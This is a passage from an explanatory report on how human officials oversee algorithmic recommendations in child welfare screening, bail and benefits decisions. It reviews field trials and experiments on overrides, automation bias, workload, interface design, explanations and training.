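Agencies rarely know which of their system's outputs were wrong. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, learned of some wrong outputs because of a software fault, which De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

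Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to investigate each report of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 they began to see a risk score from 1 to 20, based partly on the predicted chance that the child would be placed outside the home. If the placement score was 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as "mandatory", but staff could still decline it with a supervisor's approval. The fault made some database queries return zeros, so staff saw the wrong score for some families. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen and done.

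Staff investigated 66% of the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They handled the tool's errors better when the score was too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the others. Investigations of the underestimated families led to services more than half the time, compared with 15% for the others, so most of the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile.

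If the mandatory mark is treated as a recommendation, the catch rate is 43% and the false override rate is about 34%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.24, far below Office C's. But "wrong" here means only that the tool displayed a different number from the one it should have calculated. A correctly calculated score can still flag a family that needs no visit, so some of the overrides counted as false were probably good decisions.

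The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* is more cautious. It counts only 41 reports that the tool mistakenly marked as mandatory. Staff seemed more likely to investigate these than similar reports without the mark, and the investigations less often led to services. This may indicate over-reliance in the cases where an override needed a supervisor's approval, but 41 reports are too few to be sure.

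The researchers could also partly predict from a family's details whether its score would be wrong, so the fault was not random. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more obvious trouble, which staff could hear about in the call. If so, these errors were easier to catch than most.

Staff could still see the family history that the tool had lost in the original records, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers wondered whether this earlier experience had helped, but *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of the same kind of hotline decisions, found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors. Access to independent records therefore looks like the better explanation, though nobody tested this by withholding the records from some staff.

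### What caseworkers say about a score

Records of decisions do not show why officials disagreed with a score. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county randomly chose which teams could see a score from 1 to 20, and those teams looked at it only after a first discussion.

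The score changed the outcome in just two cases. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, then saw a score of 16 and reconsidered some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to pass on new concerns to colleagues who were already reviewing a report about the child. Across all the reports, the score was not significantly associated with the decision.

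When a score agreed with the team's view, caseworkers welcomed it and never questioned it. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted the team's view, they looked for reasons it might be wrong.

Some of the caseworkers' reasons for overriding the tool were good. They knew it could not take account of the new allegation, a recent divorce or a parent's decision to stop medication. Other reasons were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers sometimes explained a score by a parent's criminal record, which the tool did not use. An official's reason for an override can therefore sound sensible but have nothing to do with how the system works.

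Officials with this habit of accepting scores they agree with and explaining away the rest would dismiss accurate scores as well as inaccurate ones. Eiermann and colleagues did not follow the children afterwards, so their study cannot show how many of the scores that teams dismissed were right. The county had also just introduced the tool, and caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them.

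It is also unclear what counts as an override when a system gives only a score. A team that sees a score of 12 and does not investigate has not rejected anything. Researchers must choose their own cut-off before they can calculate a catch rate, and a different cut-off would give a different rate.

### A trial that followed the children

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) did follow the children. It reports a randomised trial of 4,681 children in another Colorado county, run from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five decided which families to investigate, and could see a risk score for some households but not others. The score predicted whether the agency would remove a child from home within two years. It was based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not include the new allegation.

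Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records for signs of harm, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. Among children whose teams could see the score, an index combining six measures of harm was 0.05 standard deviations lower, and injury admissions were 21% lower. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference in the index is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and the difference in injuries is just short of significance (p = 0.068). The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

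The teams with the score investigated no more families than the teams without it, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often. But among children the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was lower when they had seen the score, which suggests that they were leaving out the right families. Anyone who measured only agreement with the score would have missed this difference and concluded that the tool had no effect.

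The most direct evidence on the quality of overrides comes from children with the highest possible score, 20. Among those whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above when they had. This suggests that teams were mostly right when they overrode the tool, although the comparison involves few children and the difference is again not quite significant (p = 0.070).

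Grimon and Mills found a possible explanation in the teams' notes. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. The score may have saved them from piecing together the history, leaving them more attention for the new allegation. The benefits were also concentrated in complicated cases.

To test whether the score would have done better alone, the researchers simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Teams with the score did slightly better than the rule, even under assumptions that favoured the rule, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The case for the teams is stronger on fairness, because the rule would have investigated noticeably more Hispanic and low-income children without an apparent gain in safety.

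In a more recent trial, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score along with the usual records. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Officials in Northampton moved towards the score and those in Colorado did not, yet both trials report better outcomes, so how closely officials follow a system is a poor guide to how well they use it.

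The Northampton outcome is harder to interpret, though. Grimon and Mills warn that repeat reports are a noisy measure of harm, because they depend on who is able to notice and report it. A child who has moved to foster care might also be reported less often simply because he is no longer at home.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Most agencies cannot calculate a catch rate from their own results, because the decision determines which results they see. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if a judge releases him, and a child welfare agency learns what is happening in a home only if someone visits. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

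Court records can't show whether a judge was right to jail defendants whom a system would have released, because they don't show what those defendants would have done if released. Suppose a system would release 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them and jails the other 20. Of the 80, eight miss a court date or get arrested again. If all 20 jailed defendants would have done the same, the judge prevented 20 failures, and releasing all 100 would have led to 28. If none of them would have, the judge jailed 20 people unnecessarily.

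Uncertainty about how jailed defendants would have behaved if released can make it impossible to tell whether judges do better or worse than an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) assumed first the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant in an American city. Depending on the assumption, between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

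They narrowed this down by using the way courts hand out cases:

1. Defendants go to judges more or less at random, so each judge sees a similar mix of people.
2. Some judges are more lenient. Their results show what happens when people whom a stricter judge would have jailed go free.
3. By comparing many judges, the researchers estimated what would happen if judges released everyone below a given risk score.
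4. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

The third step goes beyond the data, because no judge releases everyone. The researchers got similar results when they made this estimate in other ways. The fourth step matters because a judge who releases more people will usually see more of them fail to return. That could reflect her view of how many people to jail, and doesn't show how well she can pick out the risky ones.

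Grimon and Mills avoided much of the problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigated a family. But an investigation can also prevent harm. If a child stays healthy after a visit, the visit may have been unnecessary or it may have worked. That is why the comparison of children whom nobody visited is useful.

The benefits office has the same difficulty. If an official accepts the refusal of the cleaner's claim and she does not appeal, nothing in the records marks the decision as wrong.

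### Bail judges who override badly, and a few who do it well

The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study see two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest, along with a recommendation to release or detain. The data begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, and the city used this version of the tool until early 2020.

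On average, the judges' overrides led to worse outcomes. Among the people they released, the share who missed court or were rearrested was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by tossing a coin.

The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the two groups resembled Office A and Office B. They had similar years of experience, and the only notable difference in their backgrounds was that the 10% were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

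The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily influenced by other defendants' cases. After hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they jailed more low-risk defendants, with no visible benefit.

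It would make more sense for courts to find out what the best judges look at and teach it to the rest than to ban overrides because of the average result. A ban would also block overrides by the judges who improve on the system. Relying on human judgment in general would leave the other 90% of judges overriding as they do now. The study did not test, however, whether other judges can learn what the best ones do.

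These differences also limit what a trial with one judge can show. The well-known randomised trial of a pretrial risk score by Imai and colleagues (2023) evaluated a single judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. Eiermann and colleagues list it among studies in which the effects of such tools were uneven, modest or not statistically significant. In a court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied, the result could depend mostly on which judge volunteered.

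Recommendations can influence judges even when judges override them often. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if something goes wrong.

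Elections seem to have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then went back to normal. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, so there is little sign that following the algorithm more often improved the judges' decisions.

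### Why field studies and experiments seem to disagree

Green (2022) concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. Laboratory studies often support this by showing that people follow wrong advice. In most of these field studies, officials tend to depart from the advice instead.

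Part of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things. In experiments they usually measure how often people accept wrong advice, while in field studies they often measure how often officials override the system at all. Officials in Office B override it often but still accept 95 of the 100 wrong recommendations, so both kinds of study could describe the office accurately.

The officials also know more than participants in an experiment, who often have only what is on the screen. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could hear the caller and open the family's records. The teams in Douglas County had formed a view before they saw the score, so they had a position to defend.

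Whether officials defer to an algorithm or reject it may depend most on the kind of task. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* points out that most research on automation bias has used diagnostic tasks, such as finding a fault or an illness, which have an answer that someone could in principle know. Studies of people rejecting algorithms have mostly used forecasts, such as whether a student will do well. Nobody can check now whether a child will be in foster care in two years, so an official can always tell herself that the score is wrong about this family.

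If this is right, the field evidence is a poor guide to many benefit decisions. The cleaner's income is a fact that officials can check in the file, so her case is more like reading a medical scan than deciding bail. An agency should not assume that its benefits officials will be as independent as child welfare workers. They might defer to the system too much on questions of fact and too little on forecasts.

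### When the official has another legitimate aim

Every calculation so far depends on knowing which recommendations are wrong. A recommendation can be wrong even when the prediction behind it is accurate, because the prediction covers only part of what the official has to consider.

In the Colorado trial, following the law can mean departing from the score, even when the prediction is good. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and the score is low. A family with a long history may have a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

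The score measures risk, but an official also has to decide where an investigation would help. About 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. They might still be at high risk, but investigating them again could add little, and investigating a child with a lower score might do more good.

The law determines which aims can justify an override. Angelova and colleagues could assess overrides relatively easily because bail judges in the city they studied may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. A judge there could not justify jailing a defendant to teach him a lesson. The researchers also checked whether the judges cared more about some types of misconduct or treated some groups of defendants differently, and found that neither was likely to explain the results.

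Sentencing is different, as Angelova and colleagues note, citing Stevenson and Doleac. A judge may pursue several aims at once, while the algorithm usually predicts only something like reoffending. Suppose a judge gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence than the risk score suggests because she thinks he is less to blame than a 35-year-old would be. If he reoffends, the score was right about the risk, but that does not make the sentence a mistake. Researchers who counted it as one would be judging her only on preventing reoffending, an aim she was entitled to balance against others.

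The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites Stevenson and Doleac among researchers who found that risk tools rarely reduced imprisonment as expected, largely because judges differed so much in how far they followed the tools. Some of those judges may have been bad at predicting risk, while others may have understood the prediction but given more weight to something else.

The choice of standard can change an office's figures a great deal. Suppose that 30 of the 45 right recommendations overturned in Office C were refusals of people just over the income limit, and that the law lets officials pay in cases of hardship. By that standard, the refusals were wrong and the officials were right to override them. If there were no other such cases, the system made 130 errors instead of 100. Officials caught 80 of them and wrongly overturned only 15 right recommendations, which leaves 65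 errors. Overrides therefore halved the office's errors, although they seemed to achieve almost nothing by the earlier standard.

If officials may name their aim afterwards, any override can look right. A prejudiced official could say that he was considering "the wider circumstances". Written guidance on proper grounds for an override helps, provided that the agency also checks whether officials apply it to everyone. If hardship justifies paying one claimant who is £10 over the limit, it should also justify paying the next one in the same position. If the law allows no exception for hardship, an official who pays anyway has made an error, even if the motive was kind. The agency may want to ask for the law to change, but it should not count the payment as an override that corrected a mistake.

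## Time, workload and the way recommendations are shown

Even when the rules protect officials' time, they can check only as many files as fit into a day. Suppose each official in the benefits office decides 30 claims a day and has six hours for them after meetings and breaks. Opening a claim, reading the recommendation and recording a decision takes four minutes, or two hours for all 30 claims. A full check of the wage records and the claimant's documents takes another 20 minutes, the middle of the range Nevada expects for appeals. The remaining four hours are therefore enough to fully check 12 of the 30 claims.

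If she picks those 12 at random, and a full check always reveals a mistake, she will catch 40% of the wrong recommendations. The office now catches the same share, so its officials may be checking very well but have no time to check more.

| Claims a day | Time left for full checks | Full checks | Share of claims checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 hours | 15 | 100% |
| 20 | 4 hours 40 minutes | 14 | 70% |
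| 30 | 4 hours | 12 | 40% |
| 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 10 | 25% |
| 50 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 8 | 16% |

When an official's workload rises from 30 claims to 40, the share she can check falls from 40% to 25%, because each extra claim takes time for routine work and also needs its own check. To check every claim, the office would need 13 or 14 officials instead of seven.

The office could also choose better which claims to check. Officials have time for 400 full checks a week. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations are refusals, they can check all the refusals and 100 payments, so an official will open the cleaner's payslip. But the office would miss more wrong payments. In Britain, the 600 unchecked claims would probably count as automated decisions.

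### Quotas and other tasks

The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift but gives no number. An office can calculate one from its own timings. If officials fully check every refusal but no other claims, the average claim takes ten minutes and the maximum is 36 claims a day. Many offices set a minimum instead, which puts pressure on officials to process more claims.

The checklist also says that people should do no other tasks while they oversee a system, should rotate between tasks to avoid habituation, and should have "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or distressing. A benefits official can't separate overseeing the system from deciding claims, since she does both in the same file. But the office can keep phone calls out of the hours she spends on claims. An hour of calls a day would leave her time for nine checks instead of 12.

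*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* shows how people oversee an AI when they have far too little time. Its 12 participants, who were experienced at marking students' work, had 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had marked 82 answers, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Most started re-marking every answer themselves. They found this inefficient and frustrating, and some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the job in their free time. Afterwards they preferred to concentrate on certain answers, such as those of students who had narrowly failed.

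When they designed their own screens, two of the four workshop groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer, partly because it drew them back into marking. Leaving it out might suit someone who samples a system's output, but every benefit claimant needs a decision. The workshops also didn't measure how many of the AI's errors participants found.

More time helps only if officials know what to look for. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or invented digits, about 77% of those from the wrong row or year, and 31% of those where seeing the error required understanding the reporting rules. They spent about 55 seconds on a figure whether it was right or wrong, so a manager could not have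 used the timings to tell which errors had made them hesitate. After adjustment for other factors, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

An official who decides before seeing the AI's recommendation cannot anchor on it. Judges need this protection too, because *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists experiments in which anchors influenced professional magistrates.

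Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether seeing an AI's assessment before judging a case affects people's accuracy. The 150 participants, recruited online in Spain, read witness statements in three simulated criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. Half saw the AI's assessment before giving their own judgment, and half judged first. In the last case, the AI contradicted the witnesses. Of those who judged first, 66.2% got this case right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the AI's answer.

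The 66.2% overstates the benefit because it describes people who had not yet seen any advice. Once they had seen it and could revise their answer, only 43.2% were right. In the other group, 34.2% were right with the advice on the screen, and chance could explain the difference between the groups. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, 31.3% of those who answered before seeing the advice and 29.5% of the other group got all three misleading cases right.

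Few participants adopted the AI's wrong answer outright. In the first experiment, 25 of the 150 did so, while 67 settled on "medium", halfway between the witnesses' account and the AI's answer. An official can compromise in this way when setting an amount, but not when deciding whether to pay at all.

Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicting defendants' behaviour before trial were most accurate if they made an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's. So making an estimate first may help in some tasks. The child welfare teams in Douglas County discussed each report before they saw the score, and hardly ever changed their decisions afterwards. Deciding first may have protected them from wrong scores or made them ignore correct ones. The county did not try showing the score first.

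*Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) recommends the method but notes that some users may feel it prolongs decisions. In the benefits office, deciding properly without a recommendation requires a full check, and officials have time to do this for 12 out of 30 claims. If the office used the method only for refusals, officials would know that any hidden recommendation was to refuse, so the office would have to hide some "pay" recommendations as well.

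### Advice on request, pauses and required corrections

Another approach is to make people stop and think before they can accept advice. Psychologists call these methods cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them in an experiment with 199 people recruited online.

Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. In the first of three forcing designs, participants chose first and could then revise their answer. In the second, they saw the advice only if they clicked a button, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately.

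| Result | No AI | Advice straight away | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, this implies that forcing reduced accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. That drop may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing could lower overall accuracy in the benefits office, where 90% of recommendations are right, because a gain of 19 points on a tenth of the claims would not make up for a loss of five points on the rest.

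Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three designs, which gives no reason to prefer one. The designs do differ in how much time they take. A 30-second wait on 30 claims takes 15 minutes a day, less than one full check, but nothing makes the official open the payslip while she waits. Advice on request takes almost no time, but a hurried official can ask for it on every claim. If she never asks for it and doesn't check the documents either, she will do worse than the system. People also tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they liked and trusted the system less, so an office that chose its design by staff satisfaction could easily pick the wrong one.

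Later results are mixed. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a forced pause improved decisions when it appeared only while participants' trust in the AI was high. An office would need a way to detect those moments. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Assessing that risk is much closer to a government decision than choosing ingredients is, so this result should count for more here.

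Some screens require extra work only when people reject the output. Beck and colleagues made half their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. Those participants rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared after adjustment. The typing raised the threshold for overriding and barely changed participants' ability to tell right figures from wrong ones (d′). This supports the case for making accepting and rejecting equally laborious. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, but at 75 pence it was a small incentive.

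### Confidence scores

Under the EDPS checklist, outputs should appear with a confidence score. The score can help officials decide where to spend their time, as long as it is accurate, meaning that about 90% of recommendations marked "90% confident" are right.

Suppose the system marks 200 of its 1,000 recommendations as uncertain, and 60 of the 100 errors are among them. The officials check all 200, then use their remaining time to check 200 of the other 800 at random. They would find about 70 errors, compared with about 40 if they picked all 400 at random. One workshop participant in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* wanted to work this way, starting with the answers "where they need me most".

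A confidence score might not help the cleaner. The system added up her two wage entries correctly and had no data suggesting they were wrong, so it could give a very high score to its finding that she earned too much. A score based on the system's data can't reveal an error in that data, so officials still need to check some recommendations with high scores.

People don't always use confidence scores. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets responded clearly to whether advice came with high or low confidence, but the public's answers did not differ significantly between the two. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw a warning when the AI was uncertain did not do significantly better than those who saw only an explanation. Warnings did not solve the problem in the knee-scan study either. Using the scores to allocate checks seems safer than showing them to officials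 and relying on them to slow down.

### When explanations help

Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), treat people as weighing the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. On this account, people will use an explanation if it makes checking the answer easier than working it out alone. According to *AI Watchdog*, the paper's five studies, with 731 participants, found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier in this way.

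If the benefits office tells an official only that "Income was the main factor in this recommendation", she has nothing to check. It could instead show her a list with two payments of £950 from the same employer in the same month and a link to the payslip, so that she can find the duplicate in seconds. The list would also save much of the 20 minutes that a full check takes, so officials could check more claims.

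A clear explanation can do harm where the evidence is harder to check. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. Some saw recommendations from a machine-learning system. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became significantly less accurate. They had no straightforward record, such as a payslip, to check the recommendation against, and the explanation may have made it more persuasive.

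*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave gaps for people to fill in themselves, with 264 participants looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. In both tasks, people can use the explanation to check the answer, so this result fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' account.

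Fairness explanations address how a system treats different groups. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that they made parole decisions fairer in an experiment. However, it measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which includes cases where the AI was right.

Language models can give fluent explanations for wrong answers. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models in decisions, cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led users to overestimate the models' accuracy. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a Wharton School paper which found that AI answers made people more accurate when the AI was right and significantly less accurate when it was wrong.

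A draft ruling like the ones in Nevada is one long explanation, so a referee who reads only the draft may find it convincing for the wrong reasons. The draft would be easier to check if every finding of fact linked to the supporting passage in the hearing record and every rule linked to the text of the law.

### A second official

The four-eyes principle requires a second person to review a decision. The EDPS describes two versions. In a sequential review, the second official sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In a parallel review, both decide separately. The EDPS considers sequential review well suited to administrative decisions that allow time for reflection, but in its checklist it asks for independent oversight when a decision has legal effects or a high impact. Refusing a benefit claim has both, so independent review seems the better choice there.

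Survey researchers have long known that a coder who checks how another has classified people's replies tends to correct too little. Beck and colleagues describe a 2012 framework that gives four reasons for this. Checkers try to save effort, use mental shortcuts, are swayed by how competent or familiar the source seems, and assume an existing answer must have some logic behind it. Beck and colleagues applied the framework to AI suggestions and did not test second reviewers.

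In the benefits office, the first officials let 60 wrong recommendations through. If a second official decides separately and has the same 40% catch rate, she will catch 24 of them. If seeing a colleague's signature halves her catch rate, she will catch 12. Both numbers are probably too high, because the errors the first officials missed are likely to be harder to catch. Both officials also see the same recommendation, so the system can influence the second official even if she decides separately from the first. Hiding the output from her would solve this, and would also help the office measure the system's influence.

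If two officials decide each case separately, someone has to settle their disagreements. There would be about 87 disagreements a week if each official overrode the AI at the office's current rate. Agudo and colleagues would go further by having a person decide first, the AI give a second opinion, and a human auditor or committee examine the differences.

Reviewing every claim a second time would require about seven more officials. The office could instead use those seven to give whoever decides each claim enough time to check the file fully, which should catch more errors than two hurried readings. A second official is therefore most useful once the first has enough time, or when the difficulty is in judging the claim rather than finding a document.

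Some agencies require a second person's approval only when an official overrides the system. In Catalonia, officials assess prisoners' risk of reoffending with a system called RisCanvi, and a different person has to validate any change to its estimate. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time. The extra step makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, though it may not be the cause of the low rate. An office that has time to review 100 claims a week a second time would do better to choose them from refusals, whether or not the official followed the system.

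### Experiments with officials are rare

Agudo, Beck, Buçinca and their colleagues all recruited participants online. Participants in the research on explanations included clinicians, and those in the research on confidence scores included military cadets. The Douglas County teams were public officials making real decisions, but they all saw the score at the same stage, so their decisions can't show whether it matters when officials see the score.

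Online participants may rely on AI more than officials would. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four others. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, whereas five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome. But experts can also show automation bias, as they did with the knee scans.

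An agency could test this itself at little cost. The Colorado counties randomised which child welfare teams saw a score. The benefits office could likewise show a random half of its claims on a screen that puts the payslip beside the recommendation, and the rest on the old screen.

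## Training that changes how officials decide

More time and a clearer screen help the officials in the benefits office only if they know what to look for and act on what they find. Training can help with both, but it may also teach them only where the buttons are. A trainer could use the cleaner's claim for three different aims:

| Aim | Task for the official | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
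| Operating the system | Reject the recommendation on a practice claim and enter a payment | She can find the control |
| Knowing its limits | Explain when the system miscalculates someone's income | She knows that it can count the same wages twice |
| Judging its outputs | Decide 20 claims, some with doubled wages, without knowing which | She notices the fault in a file and leaves correct refusals alone |

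Only the task of judging outputs is decision-behaviour training, which practises and measures how officials respond to recommendations, including wrong ones.

Officials also need to know how to interpret a tool's output and how often it is right. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes a tool in the Basque Country that scores the risk of severe violence by a partner. Judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret it, and sometimes followed it uncritically. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, a policy brief for the German research institute ZEW, cites a study of British police who thought a face recognition system was right three times as often as it was. Telling them the real figure might have corrected this.

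But people can know a lot about AI and still judge it badly. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people using ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and those who knew more about AI overestimated it more. An office that quizzed its officials on how the system works could pass the most overconfident ones.

### Practising on files with known answers

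The office can build exercises from old claims, with the names removed, once it has established the right outcome. These four practise different parts of an override:

1. The official reads the cleaner's wage record and payslip, then writes down "pay" or "refuse" and the document that settled it. Only then does she see the recommendation. If it differs from her answer, she has to find the fact that explains the difference.
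2. She compares two claims that look alike. In one, an employer has reported the same £950 twice. In the other, the claimant has two jobs that each pay £950, so the refusal is right. She has to find the detail that separates them.
3. She enters an override in a training copy of the software and writes her reason: "The payslip shows one payment of £950, but the wage record lists it twice." A colleague playing her manager questions her about this decision, and also about a recommendation she accepted.
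4. After 20 files, she sees which wrong recommendations she accepted and which right ones she overrode, with the document that should have changed her mind. A week later she gets new files with the same problems.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a medical review, recommends similar exercises for doctors, including simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but does not test them.

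Better evidence supports deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation. Agudo and colleagues found that most of the benefit disappeared once people had seen the AI's advice. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, found a benefit that remained after people saw the advice. In this randomised experiment, 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Two of the three groups saw AI advice, half of it misleading.

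When the advice was misleading, those who had decided first gave the right final answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 37.3% for those who had seen the advice first. When the advice was sound, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, a difference that chance could explain. If the same figures held in the benefits office, where 90% of recommendations are right, overall accuracy would rise by less than one percentage point. The trainee teachers also decided first during the test, so it is unclear whether officials who practised this in a classroom would keep doing it at a screen that shows the recommendation straight away.

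Researchers at MIT have automated exercises like the comparison of similar claims. In their 2023 method, as MIT News describes it, an algorithm finds a group of similar cases and writes a rule for them, such as ignoring the AI on pictures of highways at night. The trainee then sees an example and either answers on her own or uses the AI's prediction. If she is wrong, she sees the right answer and how accurate people and the AI are on such cases. At the end, she repeats the exercises she got wrong. A benefits office could do this by hand with a list of the system's known faults.

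*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment closest to casework. In this randomised online study, novices practised screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's predictions, quickly and with nothing at stake. They came to disagree with the AI in much the same pattern as experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they had used the written case histories, which were not available to the AI, to learn when to rely on it.

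This is encouraging, but someone can resemble an experienced worker and still be wrong. Most of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study were experienced and overrode badly. Kawakami and colleagues chose their measure because child welfare decisions often have no single correct answer. A benefits office can often check whether a decision was right, for example by using a payslip to confirm what someone earned.

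No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained serving caseworkers, judges or police officers and then measured how they handled wrong recommendations. Most of the evidence comes from school pupils, students, online workers and doctors.

### Warnings and short courses

A warning is the cheapest form of training, and it can backfire. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) split 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school into two groups. The control group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group also read about how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of its mistakes. Their whole text took about four minutes to read. All the pupils then did eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT. Four of the answers were wrong.

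| | Introduction only | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in over-reliance may be due to chance, but the rise in under-reliance was statistically significant. The pupils' d′, their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, fell from about 0.73 to 0.37. This drop is uncertain because there were so few pupils, but there is no sign that the text improved their judgment. It seems to have made them more suspicious of all answers, right or wrong. If officials in the benefits office behaved like these pupils, they would make about 228 errors per 1,000 recommendations after the introduction and about 380 after the full text.

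Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau found something similar in two image-classification experiments in which the AI's advice got worse as the task went on. According to TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, asking people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

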